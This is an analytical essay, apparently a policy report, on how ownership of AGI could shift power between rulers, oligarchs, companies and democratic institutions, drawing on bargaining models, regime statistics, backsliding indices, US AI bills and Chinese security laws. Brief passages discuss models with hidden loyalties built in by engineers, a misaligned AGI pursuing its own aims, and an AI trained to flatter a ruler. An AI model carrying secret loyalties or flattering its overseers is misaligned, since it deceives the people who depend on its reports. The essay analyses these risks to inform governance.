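Suppose first that A owns an AGI that raises his output from 4 to 40 but does nothing else for him. The ruler still needs only one oligarch, and either of them will still settle for 2, so the ruler takes nearly all the new wealth. An AI company that is rich but can't defend itself becomes a more tempting target, which weakens the hope that commercial success alone will protect private labs in an autocracy.

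The result changes if A's AGI gives him enough force, through cyberattacks or control of weapons, to remove the ruler by himself. To keep enforcing property rights, the ruler would have to leave A the whole surplus of 7, because A could get that much by removing the ruler and preying on B. The ruler does better to stop enforcing them, take B's 2 and leave A alone. A is then safe from the state, but B is less protected than before, and presumably so is everyone else. When it is A's turn to make the offer, he takes all 7, so it hardly matters who is officially the ruler.

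Others may eliminate an AI owner before he becomes too powerful to stop. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which people with power 3, 4, 5 and 10 can form coalitions to eliminate others. The three weakest have a combined power of 12, so they eliminate the strongest. If he had power 13, he could eliminate them instead. An AI owner would likewise be in most danger shortly before his system made him unbeatable, so he would have good reason to hide how close he was. That secrecy would also raise the risk of an accident.

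If the ruler owns the AGI but still needs one oligarch, less changes. Cheaper enforcement raises the surplus from 7 to 8, and the ruler keeps the extra. The oligarchs would lose more if AGI also gave him more bargaining power, since they would have fewer chances to make the offer. Surveillance could also hurt them, because the captains in Myerson's model can punish a cheating leader only if they can share information, and a ruler who reads their messages can stop that.

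The last case, in which the ruler needs neither oligarch, is the most worrying. He pays them nothing and keeps all 7. In selectorate theory, his winning coalition shrinks towards zero and he keeps nearly all the revenue. In Boix and Svolik's model, he has passed the threshold for ruling alone. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model, arguing that AI could replace even the people who backed a coup.

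Guriev and Sonin discuss a ruler whom all the oligarchs together couldn't remove, and treat his arrival as equivalent to a transition to democracy. In their model, rulers draw strength from popular support, so even a ruler the oligarchs can't remove depends on the public. A ruler who draws his strength from AGI might not need the public. He would still enforce property rights in the example, because 7 is more than 4, but only for his own benefit. In practice he might leave owners something so that they kept working, but he would have less reason to do so if the AGI could run their businesses.

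AGI could conceivably help with the commitment problem. Autocrats can't bind themselves to a deal because nobody has the power to enforce it against them. An AGI might be able to enforce it if no single person could change its instructions. The oligarchs would need to be able to check those instructions, and the ruler would have to accept them while he still needed the oligarchs. Once he had an AGI that obeyed only him, he would have little reason to agree.

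### What the models leave out

In Guriev and Sonin's model, ordinary citizens can make a ruler strong by supporting him, but they have no payoffs of their own. Guriev and Sonin assume that preying oligarchs hurt citizens too. Citizens matter more in selectorate theory. According to the political scientist Alastair Smith (2022), rulers widen their coalition when they fear a revolt and shrink it when they fear a coup. If AGI made revolts easy to put down, rulers would lose one of their main reasons to share power more widely.

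The oligarchs in Guriev and Sonin's model cannot move abroad, whereas some AI founders do. The model also has no army, and foreign powers enter it only as a threat that makes everyone poorer. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a strong foreign enemy can make an army more loyal, because officers who overthrew the government would have to beat that enemy themselves.

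Party organisations are a more serious omission for China. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a party can make a dictator's promises believable if it controls who gets political posts and its members expect it to last. An official who is passed over this year may then stay loyal in the hope of promotion later. A single-party regime can therefore partly solve the commitment problem in a way that a purely personal dictator cannot. By Boix and Svolik's reasoning, however, this works only while the party could still remove its leader.

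The AGI in the cases above also does whatever its owner wants. A misaligned system would be another player with its own aims, and the ruler and the oligarchs might unknowingly be bargaining over something none of them controls.

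## Statistics on personalist, single-party and military autocracies

The game-theory models describe an autocracy as a ruler and the people who could remove him. Political scientists have also compiled statistics on what real autocracies did after 1945, and the closest thing to AGI in their data is the nuclear bomb. Like frontier AI, a nuclear programme takes years, a great deal of money and scarce scientists, and it could give its owner power over other countries. Governments ran nearly all nuclear weapons programmes, so researchers can use these statistics to compare regimes but not to judge whether control by a company would have been safer than control by the state.

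### Which rulers seek the bomb

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) separated personalist autocracies from all other regimes, and so challenged the long-standing consensus among scholars that regime type had almost no effect on which countries sought nuclear weapons. The numbers below are from the paper's January 2012 draft, and the published ones may differ a little.

Way and Weeks's data run from 1946 to 2009. Each country in each year is one observation, and a country drops out once it acquires nuclear weapons. They identified personalist rulers using eight questions from Barbara Geddes's research, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether country specialists regarded the politburo or its equivalent as a rubber stamp. For the years after 1999, they used another scholar's update of Geddes's data.

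Researchers disagree about which countries had a real nuclear weapons programme, so Way and Weeks repeated their analysis with two lists. With the list that includes Egypt and Libya, personalist regimes sought nuclear weapons in 7% of their years and all other regimes in 2.1%. With the other list, which leaves out those two countries but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

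Way and Weeks then adjusted for the number of neighbouring countries, military and industrial resources, income and the time a country had gone without a programme. The odds that a personalist regime was seeking the bomb were five to six times those of other regimes in their strictest models, and about eleven times in the simplest model with the first list. Most of the difference arises because the stricter models need economic data that were missing after 2000, so they leave out the years when Libya gave up its programme and North Korea completed one. A few countries therefore have a large effect on the size of the estimate, although the result held when Way and Weeks left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

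A slow programme counts as more years of pursuit, so rulers who manage programmes badly could appear more eager to have them. To rule this out, Way and Weeks also estimated the chance that a country would start a programme in a given year, which was 2.4 to 3.2 times as high under personalist rulers. This estimate rests on only 15 or 17 starts, depending on which list of programmes is used, and half of its versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

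Earlier studies mostly compared democracies with all autocracies. Way and Weeks found no significant difference between democracies and non-personalist autocracies, so grouping all autocracies together hid most of the effect of personalist rule. Suppose that personalist regimes seek nuclear weapons in 7% of years, all other regimes do in 2%, and a third of autocracies are personalist. Autocracies then average under 4%, and with so few nuclear programmes in the data, the difference between that and 2% for democracies is easy to miss.

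Way and Weeks also criticize earlier researchers for controlling for things that personalist rule itself affects, such as how often a country gets into conflicts. They compare this to measuring how education affects pay while controlling for occupation, which education helps determine. But their own result was no weaker when they controlled for conflict, so treating all autocracies as one group seems to be the more important mistake.

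They argue that a personalist ruler seeks nuclear weapons partly because he fears his own generals. Saddam Hussein restricted communication between senior officers so tightly that the Iraqi army could hardly plan or train. Such restrictions protect a ruler from a coup but leave him exposed to foreign attack. Nuclear weapons deter foreign attackers, and the scientists who build them are less able than soldiers to overthrow him. A personalist ruler also has fewer colleagues who can object to the cost. North Korea kept funding its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

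AGI would appeal to such a ruler even more than a nuclear weapon, because it could also watch the generals. But regimes probably differ less in how much they want AGI. A nuclear weapons programme earns nothing and often brings sanctions, whereas AI makes money, so democracies and party regimes have strong reasons to want it too. The nuclear record is a better guide to which rulers would accept famine, isolation or a serious accident to get AGI than to which rulers want it.

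### Which rulers finish it

Personalist rulers who wanted nuclear weapons were not necessarily good at building them. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans reports that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker, since the science was better known.

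Hymans blames management. An ISSF roundtable of security scholars on his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* describes how he distinguishes two kinds of state. In a "Weberian legal-rational" state, named after the sociologist Max Weber, officials follow rules and professional standards. In a "neo-patrimonial" one, they depend on the ruler's personal favour. Leaders meddle in both, but only the professional managers of a legal-rational state can shield their scientists from it. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's (2013) review of the book, also stresses how a state's leaders organise and manage the work.

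Outside pressure could explain some of the slowdown that Hymans attributes to poor management. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and later programmes faced export controls, inspections and, in Iraq's case, an Israeli air strike.

But evidence from inside the programmes supports Hymans. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* uses archives and fieldwork to describe both regimes as often chaotic and inefficient behind their public image. Libya's programme failed repeatedly over three decades. Alexander Montgomery, whom Way and Weeks cite alongside Hymans, also found that neo-patrimonial regimes may take longer to finish their programmes, and argued that foreign nuclear assistance can even impede a programme. Similarly, a ruler who imports chips and consultants won't necessarily get a working AI lab.

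NSI's *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, a slide presentation, borrows the term "personalist paradox" from Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan for this combination of eagerness and incompetence. But the paradox doesn't apply to every personalist ruler. Way and Weeks note that a dictator can dominate a state with a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin did in the Soviet Union. On their main list of dates, Stalin's programme took four years and Mao's nine, while North Korea's took 26. Stalin and Mao both count as personalist on the eight questions. But every project started before 1970 succeeded, including theirs, so their success is weak evidence about what such rulers could do today.

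Economic data suggest that the problem goes beyond nuclear weapons. Blattman and colleagues report that from 1961 to 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. They link the slower growth in personalist autocracies to lower productivity and some combination of weak private investment, poor public services and conflict. The possible causes they list include rulers who choose loyal subordinates over competent ones, and subordinates who tell the ruler what he wants to hear. They also warn that comparisons between countries are weak evidence for causal claims.

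A frontier AI lab needs investors who expect to keep their money and researchers who can say that an approach has failed. A personalist ruler is likely to lack both, which would make him slower to build AGI at home. If Hymans is right, such a ruler might get a better system by leaving a successful lab in private hands, because nationalising it would expose its researchers to his meddling. He could still seize the system once it worked. Nuclear programmes offer no test of this idea because there was no comparable private sector.

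### If AI replaced the distrusted officials

The competence limit arises because the capable people a personalist ruler needs might also overthrow him. Some rulers give important posts to relatives instead. Haile Selassie of Ethiopia promoted people of no standing because they posed little threat to him. An obedient AGI would also pose little threat, but unlike most of those appointees it would be competent.

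A ruler with such a system could have competent planning, administration and weapons research without creating a rival. That would remove much of the limit, but only once he had the system. Building one still takes human researchers, engineers and managers. The limit therefore protects the world best before AGI exists, and only from rulers who have to build their own. A ruler who can steal an AGI, rent one or download published weights avoids the development work that personalist regimes do badly.

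Some of the old weakness would remain. Hymans argues that professionals help a programme partly by resisting the leader's bad ideas. An AI that simply obeys would carry those ideas out faster. The AI would also depend on reports from officials who are afraid to send bad news, unless it could collect the facts itself. If its trainers were afraid of the leader, they might also teach it to flatter him.

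The ruler would also have to trust the few engineers who maintain the system not to build in the kind of hidden loyalty Davidson and colleagues describe. A suspicious ruler might respond as Saddam did with his officers, by splitting the work among rival teams and keeping their systems from communicating. This would make a coup harder, but would also waste some of the AGI's ability and make faults harder to find.

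AI would probably make incompetence much less of a limit on what personalist rulers can do, without improving their judgement. Nuclear programmes run by officials who feared the ruler usually failed slowly and harmed few people abroad, but an AGI acting on the same ruler's mistakes could do much more damage before anyone corrected them.

### Which rulers start wars

Researchers have compared how often each kind of autocracy starts military conflicts. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) cites earlier work, based on Geddes's data, in which single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist regimes were more prone to conflict. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) attributes the pattern to differences in who inside the regime can punish a leader for a bad war.

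Weeks sorts autocracies by whether others in the regime can remove the leader and whether the people around him are civilians or soldiers. In a "machine", civilian party officials can remove the leader, and in a "junta", fellow officers can. A "boss" is a civilian leader whom nobody can reliably restrain, and a "strongman" is his military equivalent. Weeks found that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Juntas restrain their leaders less from going to war, because officers are less sceptical of force than civilians.

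In an On Wisconsin interview, Weeks said that leaders of party machines know their colleagues may oust them if they start a war that goes badly. She added that the regimes that fight many wars are often the ones trying to get nuclear weapons.

Leaders' personalities make it harder to say what causes this, because someone ruthless enough to take all power for himself may also be unusually willing to fight, as Weeks and Way both accept. The finding on juntas has another weakness, because armies often take power in countries with threatened borders, where war is more likely anyway.

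For AGI, it matters whether the ruler's colleagues could still punish him for a failed attack. Their caution comes partly from the risk of defeat, so a system that seemed to offer a quick and bloodless victory could make even a single-party regime more willing to attack. A personalist ruler would be less able to judge whether such a victory was realistic. Blattman and colleagues mention that he might make mistakes such as invading a neighbour with a poor understanding of its likely resistance.

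### How each kind of regime ends

Whoever builds an AGI may no longer control it ten years later. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as over when the basic rules about who belongs to the leadership group change, even if another dictatorship follows. By this definition, Iran had two autocratic regimes in a row, the Shah's monarchy and the clerics' theocracy.

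The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for personalist and military regimes was eight. Party regimes generally lasted much longer than either. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 2% for monarchies.

Regimes also differ in how they end and in what happens to the leader. In the table, a leader counts as safe if he avoids exile, prison and death when his regime falls.

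| Kind of regime | Endings through force or its threat | Leader safe after a new autocracy | Leader safe after democratisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | Over 80% | 16% | 36% |
| Dominant-party | Over 60% | 36% | 80% |
| Military | Under half | 37% | 63% |

Officers can often negotiate a return to the barracks, and party politicians can sometimes compete in elections. A personalist ruler usually has no institution left that could protect him or enforce a promise of immunity. Including departures that the regime survived, 69% of ousted personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

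A ruler who expects to be killed if he loses power has little reason for restraint. If he has an AGI, he may use it against a crowd, a rival faction or a foreign country when a ruler with less to fear would resign. Offering him exile might reduce that danger, and Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders may need to do so when they press a personalist ruler to leave.

More than half of the autocracies that fell were replaced by another autocracy. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases where the regime was forced out, but in nearly three-quarters of the other cases. Since the Cold War, democracy has become more likely, with a chance of about two in three after a dominant-party regime falls and about one in two after a personalist regime falls. These comparisons don't control for other factors, so poverty or a weak civil society might explain both the use of force and the failure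 to democratise.

Nuclear programmes show how much the handover matters. On Way and Weeks's main list, Iran began exploring nuclear weapons in 1976 under the Shah, and the clerics who overthrew him were pursuing them in earnest by 1985. South Africa's white minority government dismantled its bombs before majority rule. An AGI would be easier to hide than a bomb, because a departing official could copy the weights and nobody could be sure he had deleted every copy.

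AGI might also make the durability figures obsolete. Personalist regimes nearly always end through coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions, the threats that an AI army and AI surveillance would be best at stopping. AGI could therefore prolong these short-lived regimes the most. It would prolong military regimes less, since their officers more often agree to give up power.

### How China and Russia changed kind

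A regime can become personalist without falling. Geddes and colleagues date a regime's end to a change in the group from which leaders come, so a party leader who takes power from his colleagues may not change the regime's start or end date. His colleagues often let him do this because each may be promoted when another is purged, even though all of them are less safe afterwards.

Scholars code such changes differently. Geddes's original classification treats the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao as single-party regimes because it gives more weight to the regime's overall structure. Way and Weeks focus on the leader's personal power, so they count Stalin and Mao as personalist leaders, but not Nikita Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin. On their measure, China has moved out of personalist rule once while the Communist Party stayed in power, and it could return to personalist rule under the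 party.

The *Autocratic Regime Data Set* page describes later data by Geddes, Wright and Frantz that include a measure of personalism and traits that vary over time. These data help, but most statistical work still needs a cut-off, and the measures Blattman and colleagues use have no natural point at which a regime becomes personalist.

Russia under Putin counts as personalist by almost any threshold. He controls the security services and chooses the top officials, and in 2016 he created a National Guard under his former bodyguard, the kind of new, loyal force that Way and Weeks ask about. Xi has filled the Politburo with allies and purged senior officers, but he has no family heir in office, and the party still promotes officials below him through a large, regular system. He would probably score closer to Mao than to Jiang, though experts could reasonably disagree on several answers.

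The statistical predictions for China depend on how its regime is classified. If it is still a single-party regime, its leader should be about as cautious about war as a democratic leader, and the regime should be durable. If it is personalist, its leader is more likely to take risks abroad and less likely to leave office peacefully. Neither prediction is precise, because there have been few large, industrialised autocracies of either kind, and none had AGI.

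Russia fits the paradox of an eager ruler with a weak programme fairly well. It has no frontier lab, although sanctions, emigration and a smaller economy also help explain that. China has labs close to the frontier and a bureaucracy that can run large technical projects, so a more personalist Xi would be in a position more like Stalin's than Gaddafi's. Among the kinds of autocracy in these data, state-held AGI seems most dangerous under a personalist ruler with a capable bureaucracy, because he would have the motive and the means to build it and few colleagues who could stop him from using it.

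## Measures of democratic decline and the risk of state-held AGI

Voters can elect a leader who then weakens the courts, the legislature and the press bit by bit, a process political scientists call democratic backsliding. Even without a coup, this can leave a country with a ruler whom few colleagues can stop. A democracy that puts AGI under government control is therefore trusting later governments as well as the current one.

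### How researchers measure decline

V-Dem's country experts score indicators such as how much a government censors the media. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator independently, mostly on scales from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. A statistical model adjusts for experts who mark more harshly than others. V-Dem then combines the adjusted scores into indices from 0 to 1, including a Liberal Democracy Index.

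From these scores, Nord and colleagues conclude that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. Autocracies outnumbered democracies by 92 to 87 and were home to 74% of the world's people. The level of democracy for the average person had fallen to where it was in 1978, while the level for the average country had fallen only to where it was in 1995. The drop is larger for the average person because several very populous countries have become less democratic.

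Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say in a commentary printed with this account that they trust the data but find some of the conclusions overstated. The average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) doubt the scores. V-Dem's model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. If years of alarming news made all the experts harsher, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed. Little and Meng therefore counted events that can be recorded with little judgement. They found that ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders evaded term limits no more often than before. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer died for doing their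 job. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such counts miss, but they think the evidence doesn't yet show this.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pessimism about the world biases how V-Dem's own experts judge democracy in their countries. Of 334 experts, a random half answered questions about democracy worldwide before questions about their own countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, this half rated the recent trend in democracy at home at 0.31, and the other half rated it at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering the global questions first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, by 0.08.

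This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough that the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. A single survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of news.

The critics have less to dispute in the American case. The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 (likely range 0.51 to 0.62) in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 involved a larger one-year drop. The dissenting investigators call this decline "the big story". Little and Meng's data end in 2021 and mostly concern elections, whereas the worst American decline was in Congress's willingness to check the president. The score for Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

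Another group of political scientists, Bright Line Watch, asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its paper *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, and had recovered to 60 by July 2026. These ratings may partly reflect general opinions of the president. The group's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that they dropped during one survey after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, which had little direct bearing on American courts or elections. V-Dem has yet to score the November 2026 midterms, so its 2025 figures still rest on the quality of the 2024 vote.

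### What AGI would add at each step

Governments that erode democracy often target oversight bodies such as courts, prosecutors and auditors first, then put pressure on the media and business, and change the electoral rules last. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced Supreme Court judges, Bukele won a second term despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. But the order varies. Media censorship is the most common tactic and is worsening in 32 of the 44 declining countries, while only about half are undermining elections or checks on the executive.

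In the United States, the Trump administration fired inspectors general at at least 17 agencies in 2025. About 70% of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left after the administration changed the division's priorities. Departures like these normally slow a government down because it has to recruit and train replacements. A government with AGI could search opponents' tax records for errors, draft charges and answer lawsuits without replacing the people who left, so officials could no longer check it by refusing or resigning. Judges could still rule against the government, but they might face far more cases than they could hear.

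Pressure on the media often works through owners. Trump has sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* and threatened broadcasters' licences. Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. He also founded Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the government. AGI could help a government trace journalists' sources, but control over access to AGI might matter more. If most businesses needed the government's AGI to compete, officials could ruin a critic's business by cutting off its access. Today, a company that angers the government can still survive on its other customers, but dependence on the government's AGI would remove that protection.

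Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance and policing systems, including American licence-plate readers and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. In both democracies and autocracies, they found pooled government data, weak rules and staff who skipped required human checks. Systems run centrally by the executive often escaped formal oversight. When many companies and agencies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. So private ownership of the tools doesn't by itself prevent this kind of abuse.

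American elections have a stronger defence, because the states run them. A March 2025 executive order demanded proof of citizenship from people registering to vote, but federal courts blocked many of its provisions. The Justice Department has sued 24 states to obtain their voter lists. With those lists, an AGI could generate challenges to millions of registrations in the weeks before a vote. But an AGI could not legally certify a result, and after the 2020 election Georgia's secretary of state refused Trump's request to "find" votes. State control of elections may outlast the other checks, although 40% of the country's election officials have left since 2020.

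### Why the number of years matters

Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. Its chance of surviving ten years in a row is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so the chance of a breakdown within ten years is about 18%. Over two years, it is only about 4%. Lending AGI to a government for a short emergency is therefore much safer than handing it over permanently, provided the government gives it back.

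The 2% figure is an illustration, and estimates from real data vary enormously.

| Basis for the yearly risk | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the United States in 2016 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Illustration | 2% | 18% |
| Same model, Germany in 1932 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Same model, 19th-century American peak | 4% | 34% |
| Democracies now in decline | 7.5% | 54% |

The model, which Good Authority published, estimates the risk of democratic breakdown from a country's income, economic growth, political history and neighbours. It puts the American risk in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year. Its estimate for Germany in 1932 is 78 times higher but still only about 2.6%, and German democracy collapsed the following year. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) also concludes from historical data that an American breakdown is extremely unlikely.

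The last row is a rough calculation from Nord and colleagues' figures. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. If the declines have lasted ten years on average, a declining democracy has about a 7.5% chance of becoming an autocracy each year. This is probably too high for the United States, because the list leaves out countries that have already recovered, such as South Korea, and includes much poorer ones, such as Niger. On the other hand, eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies joined the list only in the last two years and may still become autocracies.

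Neither estimate fits the United States well. The low estimate is based on wealth and a long democratic history, which change slowly, so it would hardly have moved during 2025, when Congress largely stopped checking the president. The high estimate is based on the assumption that the country is a typical case of decline. A yearly risk of 1 or 2% seems reasonable, but it is a judgement and could be several times too high or too low.

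AGI could change how often democracies break down. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, examines breakdowns between 1920 and 2019 and finds that affluent democracies are very likely to endure. If AGI made a country richer, it might therefore make its democracy safer. But the finding excludes wealth from sources such as oil, which can fund a government without much help from its citizens. Income from a state-owned AGI might work the same way.

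Faster technological progress would probably raise the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, while many institutions kept to their old schedules. A president might then gain several new ways to watch or coerce people between elections. If the risk depended on the amount of technological change rather than the time elapsed, a decade of such progress would carry the same risk as a century at 2% a year, or 87%. Nobody has shown that it does, and the figure is best read as an extreme case.

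AGI might also make a democratic breakdown permanent. Roughly 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave have eventually reversed, often through elections. A leader who no longer needed soldiers or officials to obey him could ignore a lost election. A risk that was tolerable when countries could recover might therefore be too great with AGI.

Nord and colleagues find that most recoveries come around the end of the first electoral cycle. A democracy already in decline would therefore do better to wait for that election before giving its government AGI, unless a foreign threat or a dangerous private project made waiting the worse choice.

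### Shares, punishments and donations

American companies are still legally separate from their government, but the government has gained new influence over some of them. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner. In August the government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had already awarded, about two weeks after Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government received a golden share, a small holding that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

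A more ordinary explanation is that democracies often own parts of companies they consider strategic. The US Treasury held about 60% of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009, and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Senator Bernie Sanders, a strong opponent of Trump, supported the Intel deal because taxpayers would share in any profits. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

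That reading is probably right about the steel and mining deals, and partly right about Intel. Share ownership is a poor measure of control here, because the government can put more pressure on a company through licences, contracts and investigations than through a passive stake. A better sign is whether the government treats companies alike. Its stake in Intel would look more like industrial policy if it had offered every chipmaker the same published terms and had not first called for the chief executive to resign.

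Selective punishment is harder to explain as industrial policy. Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. Four federal judges ruled the orders unconstitutional, but several other firms had promised free legal work to causes the administration supported instead of going to court. The Pentagon also singled out one company when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and federal courts have disagreed about that designation. These cases show that companies can still challenge the government in court, but that some will settle even when they have a good case.

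Companies also influence the government. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. When he and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but backed down within hours. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main political fund in 2025. Anthropic has financed a group that supports AI regulation.

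Campaign donations are legal, and donors who disagree partly offset each other. The worry is that a president could protect an AI's owner in exchange for money and loyal use of the AI. State and private control would then no longer be alternatives, because the president and the owner would each have helped the other escape their usual checks.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would give the government ownership of a model or command of a lab. But the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, so each would give a president who ignored the law new ways to hurt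 a lab.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add the least. Her revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have fewer rules to enforce selectively, but it keeps the power to block models. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the July version would let the secretary suspend a model's development as well as its release. A hostile president could have the secretary declare a critic's model dangerous. The lab could sue, but it might lose months of sales while it waited, and even a fast ruling would help only if the government obeyed it.

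Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. It would protect better against a reckless company than the FRONTIER Act, but a president could abuse it more easily. He could punish a lab by leaving its application undecided, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the government to issue an order and defend it. A strict deadline, after which a court would decide, would reduce this danger.

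The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators might notice an executive building hidden loyalties into a model, which outsiders could easily miss. They might also learn enough about a lab's systems and security to help a president take it over. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. A president would find it harder to use liability against one company, because injured people bring the cases and courts decide them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, shortly before the next presidential election.

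Who runs the tests matters under all three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testers would be more independent of the labs than private assessors, but less independent of the president. The June draft on which the FRONTIER Act was based had the Commerce Secretary appoint the testing centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A director with a fixed term and a duty to send results to Congress would be harder to pressure.

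US state governments offer another safeguard. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so a president who stopped enforcing the federal rules against a favoured lab could not also exempt it from California's laws.

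If Congress passed no law, a lawless president could still use contracts, export licences and the Defense Production Act against a lab. Companies would decide for themselves, within state law, whether a model was safe to release and whether to tell anyone if it wasn't. After a serious accident, Congress might quickly give the executive much broader powers. A narrow law passed before any such accident, with liability, outside testing and a blocking power that expires unless a court renews it, seems safer than either the MONITOR Act's open-ended approval or no federal law.

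## What the law lets states demand of AI companies

The bills before Congress would give American officials new powers over AI labs, but governments in the United States, China and elsewhere can already order companies to help them. Such orders, known as compelled assistance, can make a company hand over data, give officials access to a system or do technical work for them. A government might want a frontier lab's model weights, its users' conversations, the security flaws its models have found, or the engineers who could retrain a model. Legislators mostly wrote these laws with telephone networks, internet providers or tank factories in mind, so how they apply to a lab is often open to interpretation.

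### China's four laws

China's broadest provisions are in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the state security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and the military require "necessary" help from organisations and citizens.

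Other articles give officers more specific powers. With the right papers, they may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files and other items. They may requisition a company's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but they must return what they take and pay for any losses. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries the same penalties.

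Article 8 of the law requires intelligence work to be lawful, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Officers may not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and anyone may report abuses to the authorities, who must investigate. But the law gives a company no way to ask a judge to cancel a request. The legislature amended the law in April 2018, and China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018) lists that version as valid.

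An agency could cite these articles to ask a lab for a copy of its weights, a foreign user's conversations, or help searching foreign software for flaws. Officers could also come and take the files. But running a frontier model takes large data centres and skilled staff, so the agency would probably still need the lab's cooperation.

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. Article 4 now defines espionage to include stealing or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or any other data or material related to national security (*Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation, China Daily, 2023). The old definition covered only state secrets and intelligence, according to the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023). The revised law also lets state security officers inspect a company's electronic equipment and read or copy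 its data once a senior official in their own agency approves.

The wide definition may matter as much to a lab as the power to inspect, because it gives staff a reason to keep quiet. An engineer who told foreign researchers about a dangerous fault in a Chinese model might be passing on data related to national security.

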